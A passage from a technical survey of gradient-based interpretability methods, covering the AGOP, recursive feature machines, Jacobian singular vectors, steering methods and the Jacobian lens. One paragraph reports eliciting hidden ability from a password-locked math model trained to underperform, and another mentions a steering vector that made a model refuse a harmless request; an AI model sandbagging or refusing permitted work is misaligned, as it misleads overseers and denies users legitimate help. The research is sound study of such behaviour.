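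They attribute the rest to gradient descent. For each training example, gradient descent changes W by the outer product of the gradient at the layer's output and the layer's input, scaled by the error. K is an average of outer products of those output gradients, so the changes in W tend to line up with K's leading eigenvectors.

Let X hold the layer's inputs as rows, let E be a diagonal matrix of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and let S be the matrix of inner products between the examples' output gradients. At the start of training, the Gram matrix of the weight changes grows in proportion to XᵀESEX, and the matching part of the AGOP grows in proportion to XᵀES²EX. S and S² have the same eigenvectors, so the two matrices are often similar. Beaglehole and colleagues proved that this early correlation approaches 1 for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer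 and inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, under several conditions, including that the target has a linear part. They also constructed a dataset for which the correlation is low. Large random starting weights weaken the match later in training, because they contribute to both matrices without reflecting anything learned.

### Where the ansatz fails

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* proves an exact version of the ansatz for networks without nonlinearities. If adjacent layers start out balanced and training takes very small steps, WᵀW for the first layer equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of layers.

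The same paper gives a counterexample with a ReLU: f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with data spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with one hidden unit for each term computes f exactly, and its weight Gram matrix is the identity. The AGOP has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, because each unit is active on half the data and both are active on a quarter. No positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is still 0.89, so a high score doesn't rule out a substantial difference. The AGOP's eigenvalue for the sum direction is three times its eigenvalue for the difference direction, while the Gram matrix's eigenvalues are equal.

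*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP almost entirely reflects x₁ and x₂. The network must still learn x₃x₄ to fit the rare inputs, and this term needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times as large. The similarity between the AGOP and the weight Gram matrix was below 0.068.

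Both matrices are correct here. The AGOP describes what the output responds to on typical data, while the weights also reflect an ability the network almost never uses.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose a different formula for the weights. When training with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) has converged, the decay exactly balances the gradient of the loss. Writing this balance as an equation and multiplying by Wᵀ shows that WᵀW equals the average outer product of the loss gradient at the layer's input with the input itself, divided by minus the decay strength. The similarity was 0.994 in the same experiment. The formula holds only at convergence, and the match was poor for most of training.

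Other results suggest that the AGOP identifies learned directions better than the weights do. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) compares both with a known subspace. The leading AGOP eigenvectors matched it with a mean squared cosine of 0.85 to 0.96, but only 29% to 50% of the squared weights lay in it.

An AGOP taken at the input does not show how the hidden layers compute the output. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that every network that exactly fits a target with one relevant direction has the same input AGOP, even if its hidden units point in other directions whose effects cancel. The analyst has to compute the AGOP at a hidden layer to see such differences.

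### Recursive feature machines

Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to let kernel regression learn features. An ordinary kernel treats all directions in the input space alike. Their recursive feature machine measures the distance between inputs x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), where M is a learned matrix, and similarity falls off exponentially with this distance.

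M starts as the identity, which gives the ordinary distance. The algorithm fits kernel regression to the training data by solving for one coefficient per example. It then computes the predictor's gradient at every training example, averages the gradients' outer products and uses the result as the new M. It refits the regression with this new distance and repeats the cycle, typically for a few rounds. After one update, two inputs that differ only in a direction that didn't affect the predictor's output count as nearly identical, so the label of one helps predict the label of the other.

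Versions differ in how they update M. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) describes a common choice, the square root of the AGOP. Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple η of the identity, so that a direction the first fit missed can recover later. They show that one such update stretches every relevant direction by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η) relative to the irrelevant ones, where κ is a lower bound on the mean squared slope along relevant directions. With κ = 1 and η = 0.01, this minimum factor is about 10.

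On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of M correlated above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first-layer Gram matrix. The leading direction was nearly the same in two very different learners, which suggests that it depends on the task and not on the architecture.

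The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for the AGOP in particular. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced it with their own matrix in the same loop, average accuracy was 85.2%, against 85.1% with the AGOP.

The loop also depends on the first fit containing something useful. Tomàs and colleagues found that a symmetric training set for modular addition led to 0% accuracy on held-out examples, and that moving one example out of the training set raised accuracy to 98%.

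### What failure looks like

When the eigenvalues fall smoothly, there is no clear cutoff for how many directions to keep, and the chosen subspace is unstable. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) defines the top r directions only when the r-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next. Zhu and colleagues bound the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces by four times the error in the matrix divided by the smallest relevant eigenvalue. For the ring function, whose smallest relevant eigenvalue is 0.38, the bound allows an angle of up to 32 degrees when the error is 0.05. A simple way to check stability is to compute the AGOP on two halves of the data and compare the leading subspaces.

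Average scores can hide this kind of failure. If a method recovers four of five true directions perfectly and misses the fifth entirely, the mean squared cosine is 0.8. *Awakening of the Buddha* also uses the minimum squared cosine, which would be 0.

Like the gradient, the AGOP is sensitive to changes that never occur in the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always 1 or −1. The functions x₂ and x₂ + 5(x₁² − 1) then agree on every possible input, because x₁² is always 1, so they fit any training data equally well. But the second has a slope of 10 or −10 in x₁, so the diagonal entries of its AGOP are 100 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Flipping x₁ from 1 to −1 would reveal the problem, because the output would not change.

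Something similar happens in images whose border pixels are always zero. The first-layer weights on those pixels get no training signal, so without weight decay they keep their random starting values and the border appears in the AGOP. Multiplying the AGOP on both sides by the square root of the data's covariance matrix removes directions in which the data do not vary. This would remove the border from the AGOP but wouldn't help in the previous example, because x₁ varies there.

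A small, rapid ripple can also dominate the AGOP. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* considers a family of functions that includes cos(100x₁)/10 + x₂, with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π. The first term changes the output by at most 0.1 in either direction, but its mean squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for x₂. The AGOP therefore ranks x₁ first despite its negligible effect, whereas with a saturated switch it misses a large effect.

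A surprising direction sometimes ranks first because the network depends on it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell trucks from planes after adding a small star to the corner of each image, gold for trucks and black for planes. The diagonal of the AGOP highlighted the star and almost nothing else, correctly identifying a flaw in what the network had learned.

In a less obvious case, the AGOP of a network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.2 points. The size of each drop depends partly on how much of the image was replaced, but the network clearly relied on the eyes, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

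## Singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers

To compute an AGOP, the analyst must choose an output and average over many inputs. The singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers show which directions at the earlier layer matter most for a single prompt, without the analyst choosing an output in advance. The top right singular vector is the direction at the earlier (source) layer along which a small change of fixed length produces the largest change at the later (target) layer. The matching left singular vector is the direction of that change. The LessWrong post *an exploration of the j lens* describes the full set as a ranked list of steering directions.

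### Computing the top directions for one prompt

In a language model whose activations have 5,120 entries, the Jacobian between two layers at a single token position has about 26 million entries. Computing all of them takes 5,120 backward passes, one for each entry at the target layer. Power iteration finds the top singular vector without ever forming this matrix, J:

1. Choose a prompt, a source layer and a target layer, and run the prompt through the network.
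2. Pick a random vector v of length one at the source layer.
3. Compute the Jacobian-vector product Jv, which is the rate at which the target activation changes as the source activation moves along v.
4. Backpropagate Jv from the target layer to the source layer. This gives the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀ(Jv).
5. Rescale the result to length one and repeat from step 3 until v stops changing.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular vector by the square of that vector's singular value, so the component along the top singular vector comes to dominate. In the toy network that adds i, j and k, starting from (1, 0, 0) gives (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) after one round and (0.63, 0.63, 0.45) after three. The exact top singular vector is (0.63, 0.63, 0.46).

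Step 4 is ordinary backpropagation. For step 3, the analyst can approximate Jv by running the network twice, once with a small multiple of v added to the source activation and once with the same multiple subtracted, then dividing the difference between the two target activations by the distance between the two source activations. Backpropagating twice gives Jv exactly. Jᵀu is linear in u, so the gradient of its inner product with v with respect to u is Jv.

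To find several singular vectors, the analyst starts with several perpendicular vectors, applies the same steps to each, and makes them perpendicular again after every round. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, report that this takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, which is few enough to examine every pair in a model. For one prompt, computing the top 12 vectors for every pair in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B takes about half an hour on eight A100 processors.

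Convergence is slower when the singular values are closer together. If the top two are 10 and 5, five rounds shrink the second component to a thousandth of its starting size relative to the first. If they are 10 and 9.5, the second component falls only to 60%. In some language models the singular values are nearly equal from about the sixth onwards, so the lower-ranked vectors are noisy. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Both signs need testing, because adding v can change a model's behaviour when subtracting it does not.

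The technique came from image generation. In 2018, Ramesh and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The right singular vectors of the generator's Jacobian gave about 32 interpretable directions, and moving the input along one of them edited an attribute of the picture. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses the same method to steer Stable Diffusion, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. The paper runs five rounds of power iteration at the first steered step, then two at each later step, starting from the previous step's direction. For a much smaller generator of 32 × 32 images, it computes the full Jacobian and its exact singular vectors.

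### What a large singular value means

A singular value measures the length of the change at the target layer, which may not reflect how much that change affects the output. *FishBack* (2026) weights each change by how much it alters the model's output probabilities. It uses the matrix JᵀHJ, where H (the Fisher information matrix) measures how sensitive those probabilities are to small changes. Suppose J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2, but H gives the first change a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 1. The first direction then scores 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and the second scores 4 × 1 = 4, which reverses their order. Finding 50 directions this way took about as much computation as 280 partial forward passes.

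Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the layers' contributions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Jacobian approaches the identity as the source layer gets closer to the output. A matrix close to the identity has nearly equal singular values, so small changes to the matrix can change its singular vectors a lot.

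The directions also depend on the prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the Jacobians of individual layers across prompts in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The singular values were very similar from prompt to prompt, but the leading subspaces overlapped only partly. In four language models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian differed markedly from those of the individual Jacobians, so conclusions about one may not hold for the other.

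An analyst who steers a model in many small steps also has to decide whether to recompute the Jacobian as the activation moves. *FishBack* steers in 30 steps, and recomputing at every step took about 30 times as much computation as keeping the first Jacobian. It was also less accurate, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of an up-to-date one.

### Power Steering

Ayyub and Strand call their method Power Steering, after power iteration. They compared it with two other ways of finding steering vectors in Qwen3-14B. Contrastive activation addition takes the average difference in activations between prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that show its opposite, so it needs labels, as a probe does. MELBO (short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") uses nonlinear optimisation, without labels, to find a vector of fixed length that changes the target layer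 as much as possible. Power Steering solves the same problem after replacing the network between the two layers with its linear approximation.

The comparison used seven evaluations that Anthropic wrote to test for risks from advanced AI, with questions such as whether a model would accept changes to itself. Power Steering and MELBO both changed the model's answers more than the contrastive vectors did, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering almost matched MELBO on the scores the model gave to the possible answers, but MELBO had a modest advantage when the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them. Power Steering needed much less computation for each pair of layers.

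In a smaller test on the same model, the contrastive method did better in one respect. With its vector, the model still picked an answer at every steering strength tried, while strong steering with either of the other methods led to many more unclear replies. That test also used labels indirectly. Finding each method's 12 candidate vectors needed no labels, but choosing the one that controlled a given behaviour required measuring their effects on the answers.

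The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had to answer questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after seeing examples that gave only final answers. Without steering, it guessed and got 7.5% of a set of such problems right. With the best vector from a search through all 378 pairs of layers, it worked through the steps and got 80% right. This vector was not the top-ranked one for its pair of layers, so finding it required selecting among the vectors for a pair as well as among the pairs. It also raised accuracy on two-digit addition in the same format from 0% to 71%, but lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. The unsteered model could already do 97.5% of direct multiplications, so the vector probably helped it handle the format rather than adding a new ability.

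Results were weaker on open-ended prompts that asked for stories or code, where most vectors changed only style or formatting. One low-ranked vector made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a harmless letter in the voice of a lighthouse keeper. A large singular value therefore indicates a large local effect but not necessarily a recognisable behaviour, and some behavioural directions rank low.

### Finite perturbations and deep causal transcoding

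Singular vectors of the Jacobian describe the effects of infinitesimal changes, so they can miss directions that matter for steering, which makes finite changes. Suppose adding (x, y) at the source layer changes the target layer by (10 ReLU(x − 1), 0.5y). At zero the ReLU is off, so the Jacobian shows no dependence on x, and its top singular vector lies along y. But a step of length 3 along x changes the target by 20, compared with 1.5 for the same step along y. A method that takes steps of this length can find the effect of x if it starts from a suitable point. A gradient search that starts exactly along y won't find it, because the gradient with respect to x is zero there.

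Deep causal transcoding extends the linear method to finite steps. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the target layer, averaged over token positions and prompts, when the analyst adds a vector θ at the source layer. The method approximates this change with a small network:

Δ(θ) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + … + αₘσ(vₘ·θ)uₘ

Each term has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength α, and all the terms share the function σ. The analyst fits the terms by matching the derivatives of Δ at zero.

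When σ(x) = x, only the first derivative matters, and requiring the directions to be perpendicular gives the singular vectors of the Jacobian. These match the directions the network uses only if those directions are perpendicular and differ in strength.

With σ(x) = x², the fit matches second derivatives, which can determine directions that the Jacobian leaves ambiguous. Suppose the target changes by (x + x², y + y²). The Jacobian at zero is the identity, so any two perpendicular directions are valid singular vectors, including u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. But x² equals (u² + 2uv + v²)/2, and squares of u and v alone cannot produce the 2uv term, so only x and y fit. In theory, second derivatives can identify about d^1.5 randomly placed directions in d dimensions, exceeding the limit of one per dimension. The algorithm with this guarantee takes time that grows faster than d⁶, and the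 faster algorithm used in practice is guaranteed to recover only far fewer than d directions.

With σ(x) = eˣ − 1, derivatives of every order contribute, and the fit turns into a search with steps of a fixed length R. Each round has three parts:

1. Make the candidate input directions perpendicular, so that they do not all collapse onto the same one.
2. For each candidate v, run the model with Rv added at the source layer. Set u to the change at the target layer, and replace v with the gradient of the change along the old u.
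3. Rescale every u and v to length one.

The final directions may not be perpendicular, because each round ends with an update. Ten rounds with 512 candidates take 5,120 backward passes, 25% more than the 4,096 needed for a full Jacobian at that width. Nobody has proved that this version recovers the true directions.

If the step length R is very small, the first derivative dominates and the search has the same limits as the Jacobian. A very large R may produce activations unlike any the network normally produces. One way to set R is to increase it until the linear prediction for random directions is wrong by a fixed amount.

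One test used a version of Deepseek-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It answered 65% of a set of mathematics questions correctly with the password and 3% without it. Deep causal transcoding learned 512 directions from eight questions. The direction that worked best on 32 further questions raised accuracy without the password to 23% on 100 new ones. The search recovered about a third of the hidden performance, though selecting the direction again used labelled answers. The nonlinear steps may add less for ordinary steering, since Power Steering came close to MELBO on Qwen3-14B.

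### The detached Jacobian

The ordinary Jacobian predicts how an output changes, but multiplying it by the input does not generally reproduce the output. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden modifies the gradient calculation to produce a "detached Jacobian" that does reproduce it. Many operations in a transformer have the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix or number that depends on the input. The detached Jacobian holds A(x) fixed at its value for the prompt being studied and differentiates only the remaining x.

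The activation function Swish, which multiplies x by sigmoid(x), shows the difference between the true derivative and the detached slope, which holds the sigmoid constant. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. The detached slope is also 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 reproduces the output. The true derivative is 1.091, because the sigmoid also rises with x, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182, which is too large. The true derivative is better for predicting changes. Raising x to 2.1 increases the output by 0.109, which the true derivative predicts to three decimal places, while the detached slope predicts 0.088.

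Golden holds a transformer's normalisation scale factors, activation-function gates and attention weights constant. The model's final embedding, from which it predicts the next token, can then be computed by multiplying each input token's embedding by its own matrix and adding the results. The relative error was below 10⁻¹³ in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method requires models without biases (added constants) in their linear layers, and the matrices must be recomputed for every prompt. Computing them for eight tokens took about 10 seconds in Llama 3.2 3B. An approximate method that finds only the top 16 singular vectors handled prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B.

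Golden found that these matrices have very low rank, meaning a few singular values are much larger than the rest. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The input tokens nearest to the leading right singular vectors included "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with others that had no clear connection to the prompt. The left singular vectors gave possible next words, including "most" and "first".

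Reproducing the output exactly at one input cannot show that a matrix describes how the network works. For any function that turns an input x into an output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) maps x to y exactly. The case for the detached Jacobian is that it is built from the model's own weights and the gates and attention weights the model computed for that prompt.

The low rank applies to the map for one prompt. The model may still use many features overall, since another prompt can have a different map with different leading directions. Golden also notes that the map is accurate only at the exact input, not at nearby ones. The map leaves out how the model computed its attention weights, even though that computation may be the main thing the analyst wants to explain.

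The matrices can still be useful for steering. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* computes a matrix at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a new phrase, such as "Here is a painting of the", and adds the result to the layer's activation. This turned the continuation towards the Golden Gate Bridge, even where the topic fitted the text badly.

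### Singular vectors of attention weights

The methods so far need at least one prompt, but some parts of a transformer have a fixed matrix that an analyst can decompose without running the model. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by computing rᵀΩs, where r is the activation of the token that is attending (the query), s is the activation of a token it might attend to (the key), and Ω is a product of two weight matrices. Because the score is linear in r and in s separately, Ω is also the matrix of the score's mixed second derivatives, which are therefore the same for every input. Each pair of singular vectors of Ω consists of a direction in the query's activation and the matching direction in the key's.

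These directions are not necessarily features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a model whose features can be observed directly. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. Without the head, the model represented 20 features in ten dimensions as ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the head to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, whose left singular vector matched the first feature and right singular vector the second. Training had also made these two features perpendicular to all the others.

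The result held in a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the strengths that the researchers had assigned to the pairs. Those strengths were all different, so no singular values were tied.

Franco and colleagues also derived conditions under which the singular vectors match the features. When a head responds to one pair of features, training leads to a matrix of rank one. Its left singular vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the query feature's direction and Σ is the sum of the outer products of all the features that can appear in the query. The same holds on the key side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector equals the feature exactly, while slight unevenness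 makes the match approximate.

It can be poor when features overlap strongly. Suppose the query can contain only two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head responds to the first. The formula gives the singular vector (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away from (1, 0). This vector is perpendicular to the second feature, so it detects the first without interference. In general, a singular vector shows the direction along which the head reads a feature, which may differ from the direction in which the network stores it.

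In their toy model, training removed much of this problem by making the important features perpendicular. Franco and colleagues proved that this is the best arrangement when the head's matrix is fixed and overlap between features is penalised. In a large model, many heads and other components may use the same feature, so training may not be able to adjust its direction as freely.

In real models the features are unknown, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. The attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of singular vectors. If features match singular vectors, a few terms should account for most of the score when a head attends strongly to a token. The researchers found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. This supports alignment but does not prove it, because a matrix with only a few large singular values can also produce scores with few large terms. The weights show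 which directions a head could respond to, so the analyst needs real activations to know whether those directions occur.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Weights and Jacobians describe what a network responds to, and activations describe what actually varies. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, combine the two, working backwards from the last layer:

1. Find the principal components of the activations at each layer. Drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to have variance one.
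2. For every example, compute the Jacobian from this layer's rescaled activations to the features already found at the next layer.
3. Stack the Jacobians of all the examples into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors. Drop those with singular values near zero, and scale the rest by their singular values.

The third step amounts to computing an AGOP for several outputs in rescaled coordinates, which changes how the directions rank. For example, if one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and a slope of 1, and another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a slope of 20, the raw Jacobian ranks the second direction higher. After rescaling, the slopes are 10 and 2, so the first direction ranks higher. The first step removes directions that never vary, and the third removes directions that vary but have no effect on the next layer.

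Bushnaq and colleagues also wanted features that interact sparsely, so that each one affects only a few features in the next layer. To measure this, they estimated the strength of every connection with integrated gradients and deleted the weakest connections until the network's performance dropped. For any single example, the singular vectors give the sparsest possible connections, but the researchers had no proof that this holds for a whole dataset.

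They compared the method with PCA on four networks. In a transformer trained on modular addition and a network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the method isolated the features that later layers used. In the CIFAR-10 network, those features also interacted more sparsely than the principal components. In two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, the method failed to give a useful description. The connections between features were sometimes sparser than with PCA but still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

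The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Superposition would violate this assumption and could plausibly explain the failure. The failure does not confirm superposition, because a single set of directions may also describe the whole dataset poorly when the Jacobian changes greatly between prompts.

### Dictionaries trained with gradient information

Sparse autoencoders can learn more features than there are dimensions. However, they usually learn only from activations, so training penalises an error in a direction that strongly affects the output no more than an equally large error in a direction that has no effect on it. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. Gradients predicted this effect much better than the size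 of the change did, especially for small changes and in later layers.

A common kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE), called TopK, scores every direction in its dictionary for each activation, keeps the k highest-scoring directions and reconstructs the activation from them. Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE changes only the selection. It multiplies each score z by 1 + β|g|, where g is the slope of the model's prediction loss along the dictionary direction and β is a constant, set to 100,000. For example, if two directions have scores of 5 and 3 and slopes of 0.00001 and 0.0001, their adjusted scores are 10 and 33, so the second ranks higher even though it is less active. Training still minimises the reconstruction error.

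The method was tested at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Its reconstructions were about as accurate as TopK's, and replacing the model's activations with them harmed the model's predictions slightly less. With 32 active directions per token, 34% of the dictionary was inactive, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an earlier method that trains directly on the model's output.

The largest gain was in steering. On average, adding a direction from the gradient SAE's dictionary raised the probability of its associated tokens over five times as much as adding one from TopK's, and affected other tokens less. The strongest directions in the two dictionaries had similar effects. The averages differed because the gradient SAE had fewer directions that did almost nothing.

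The prediction loss depends on the actual next token, so the selection rule uses information that the model did not have when it made its prediction. This may explain part of the improvement in prediction loss.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses the singular vectors of a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts. Before training the dictionary, it projects the activations onto the most strongly transmitted directions, keeping 1,536 of 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. The paper also introduces the matched filter SAE, which learns a linear transformation of the activations together with the dictionary and uses the same directions to detect features and to reconstruct the activation.

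On SAEBench, which includes tests of how well a few features predict labelled concepts, the projected activations did better than the original ones even without an autoencoder. The matched filter SAE beat existing autoencoders when trained on the original activations. Adding the projection improved it slightly with very few features and made no clear difference otherwise, so most of its advantage came from the new design, not the Jacobian. On a second benchmark, SAE Probes, the gains were marginal. Both sets of scores are probing accuracies, which do not show that the model uses the features.

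## The Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian over many contexts

The singular vectors of a Jacobian vary from prompt to prompt and have no names. The Jacobian lens addresses both problems in language models by averaging the Jacobian over many contexts and using the model's own vocabulary to turn an activation into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

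### Definition and fitting

To predict the next token, a transformer rescales its final residual stream to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens applies the same two steps to an activation h from an earlier layer, after first multiplying h by an averaged Jacobian J:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream at position t′) / ∂(activation at position t)

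lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average covers many prompts, every position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards. It includes later positions because attention carries information forwards, so changing one token's activation can affect what the model outputs many tokens later. Every layer has its own J, which the analyst fits as follows:

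1. Run a prompt through the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one entry of the final residual stream, add up its values at all positions, and backpropagate the sum to every earlier layer. A change at position t cannot affect earlier positions, so the gradient at t contains only effects on t and later positions.
3. Average this gradient over positions. This gives one row of the prompt's Jacobian at every layer.
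4. Repeat for every entry of the final residual stream, then average the resulting matrices over prompts.

Step 2 adds the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. With prompts of equal length, this only multiplies J by a constant, which the normalisation removes. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced the final residual stream with the one from one layer earlier, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists.

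Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens to 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. Each prompt needs one backward pass per entry of the residual stream, so a model with 5,120 entries needs about 5.1 million passes for all 1,000 prompts. The lens already beat its two main alternatives when fitted to 10 prompts, and more data brought only modest improvements. Nanda, whom Anthropic asked for a public review, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that fitting a lens to four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors for the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Once the lens is fitted, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication.

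### Lens vectors and the J-space

At each layer, every token has a lens vector, Jᵀw, where J is the layer's average Jacobian and w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Ignoring the final normalisation, this vector is the gradient of the token's score, averaged over contexts and over current and later positions. The inner product of an activation with the "spider" vector therefore gives the score for "spider", up to a factor that is roughly the same for all tokens.

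Unlike singular vectors, lens vectors can overlap and can outnumber the dimensions of the space, so they can in principle match features in superposition. In the triangle example, the summed outer products could not determine the three feature directions. If each feature had its own output token, the lens vectors would point along exactly those directions. The vocabulary would identify them without labels from the analyst. However, the lens has no vector for a feature without a token.

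Because there are more tokens than dimensions, the lens vectors usually span the whole space, and any activation can be written as a combination of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that equal a sum of at most k lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. They chose this limit after finding that, in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors improved the reconstruction of a typical activation by more than random directions did. The J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its members can give an activation outside it. In the triangle example with k = 1, the J-space would be three half-lines.

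The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which one theory of consciousness describes as a shared store in the brain that many separate processes read from.

The analyst can also intervene on an activation by adding a lens vector, removing one, or swapping two. To swap, the analyst finds the combination of the two vectors that best fits the activation, exchanges their weights and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose "spider" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.3, 0.4, 4) contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". Exchanging the weights gives (2.3, 2.4, 4), and the third entry stays the same.

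### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies normalisation and unembedding directly to an activation. This amounts to setting J to the identity matrix, and it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Suppose (1, 0) means "cat" and (0, 1) means "dog" at the output, but later layers swap the two entries. The logit lens would decode a middle-layer activation of (1, 0) as "cat", although it leads to "dog". The Jacobian lens would decode it as "dog", because J would include the swap.

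The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) also corrects for differences between layers. It learns a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known single-word concept that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted next word. They measured how often each lens ranked the concept among its top k words at any layer, and combined the results over a range of k. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on multi-step facts and associations, and by a substantial margin on translation, arithmetic, planned rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a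 full stop or a line break.

One question had the answer "red", with "Mars" as an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens's top-ranked word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens produced "red" from 38% of the way through.

The tuned lens is fitted by regression, which picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, so its output includes conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. Nanda points out that a derivative measures the effect of adding very slightly more of the concept, a change too small to trigger the later computation. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of its predictive advantage over the logit lens came from adding a vector that is the same for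 every input.

On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for that concept. Swaps with Jacobian lens vectors also succeeded substantially more often in all three Claude models tested.

The ranking reversed for next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. This is acceptable in a tool for finding intermediate concepts, but it means next-token accuracy is a poor test of whether the lens works.

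### Swapping intermediate answers

Finding "spider" at a middle layer does not show that the model uses it, so the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for "ant", and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each with a random replacement from the same category. The top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

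Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept. If instead the "spider" vector partly overlapped with the vector for "8", so that swapping in "ant" directly added some "6", the two swaps should start to work at the same depth.

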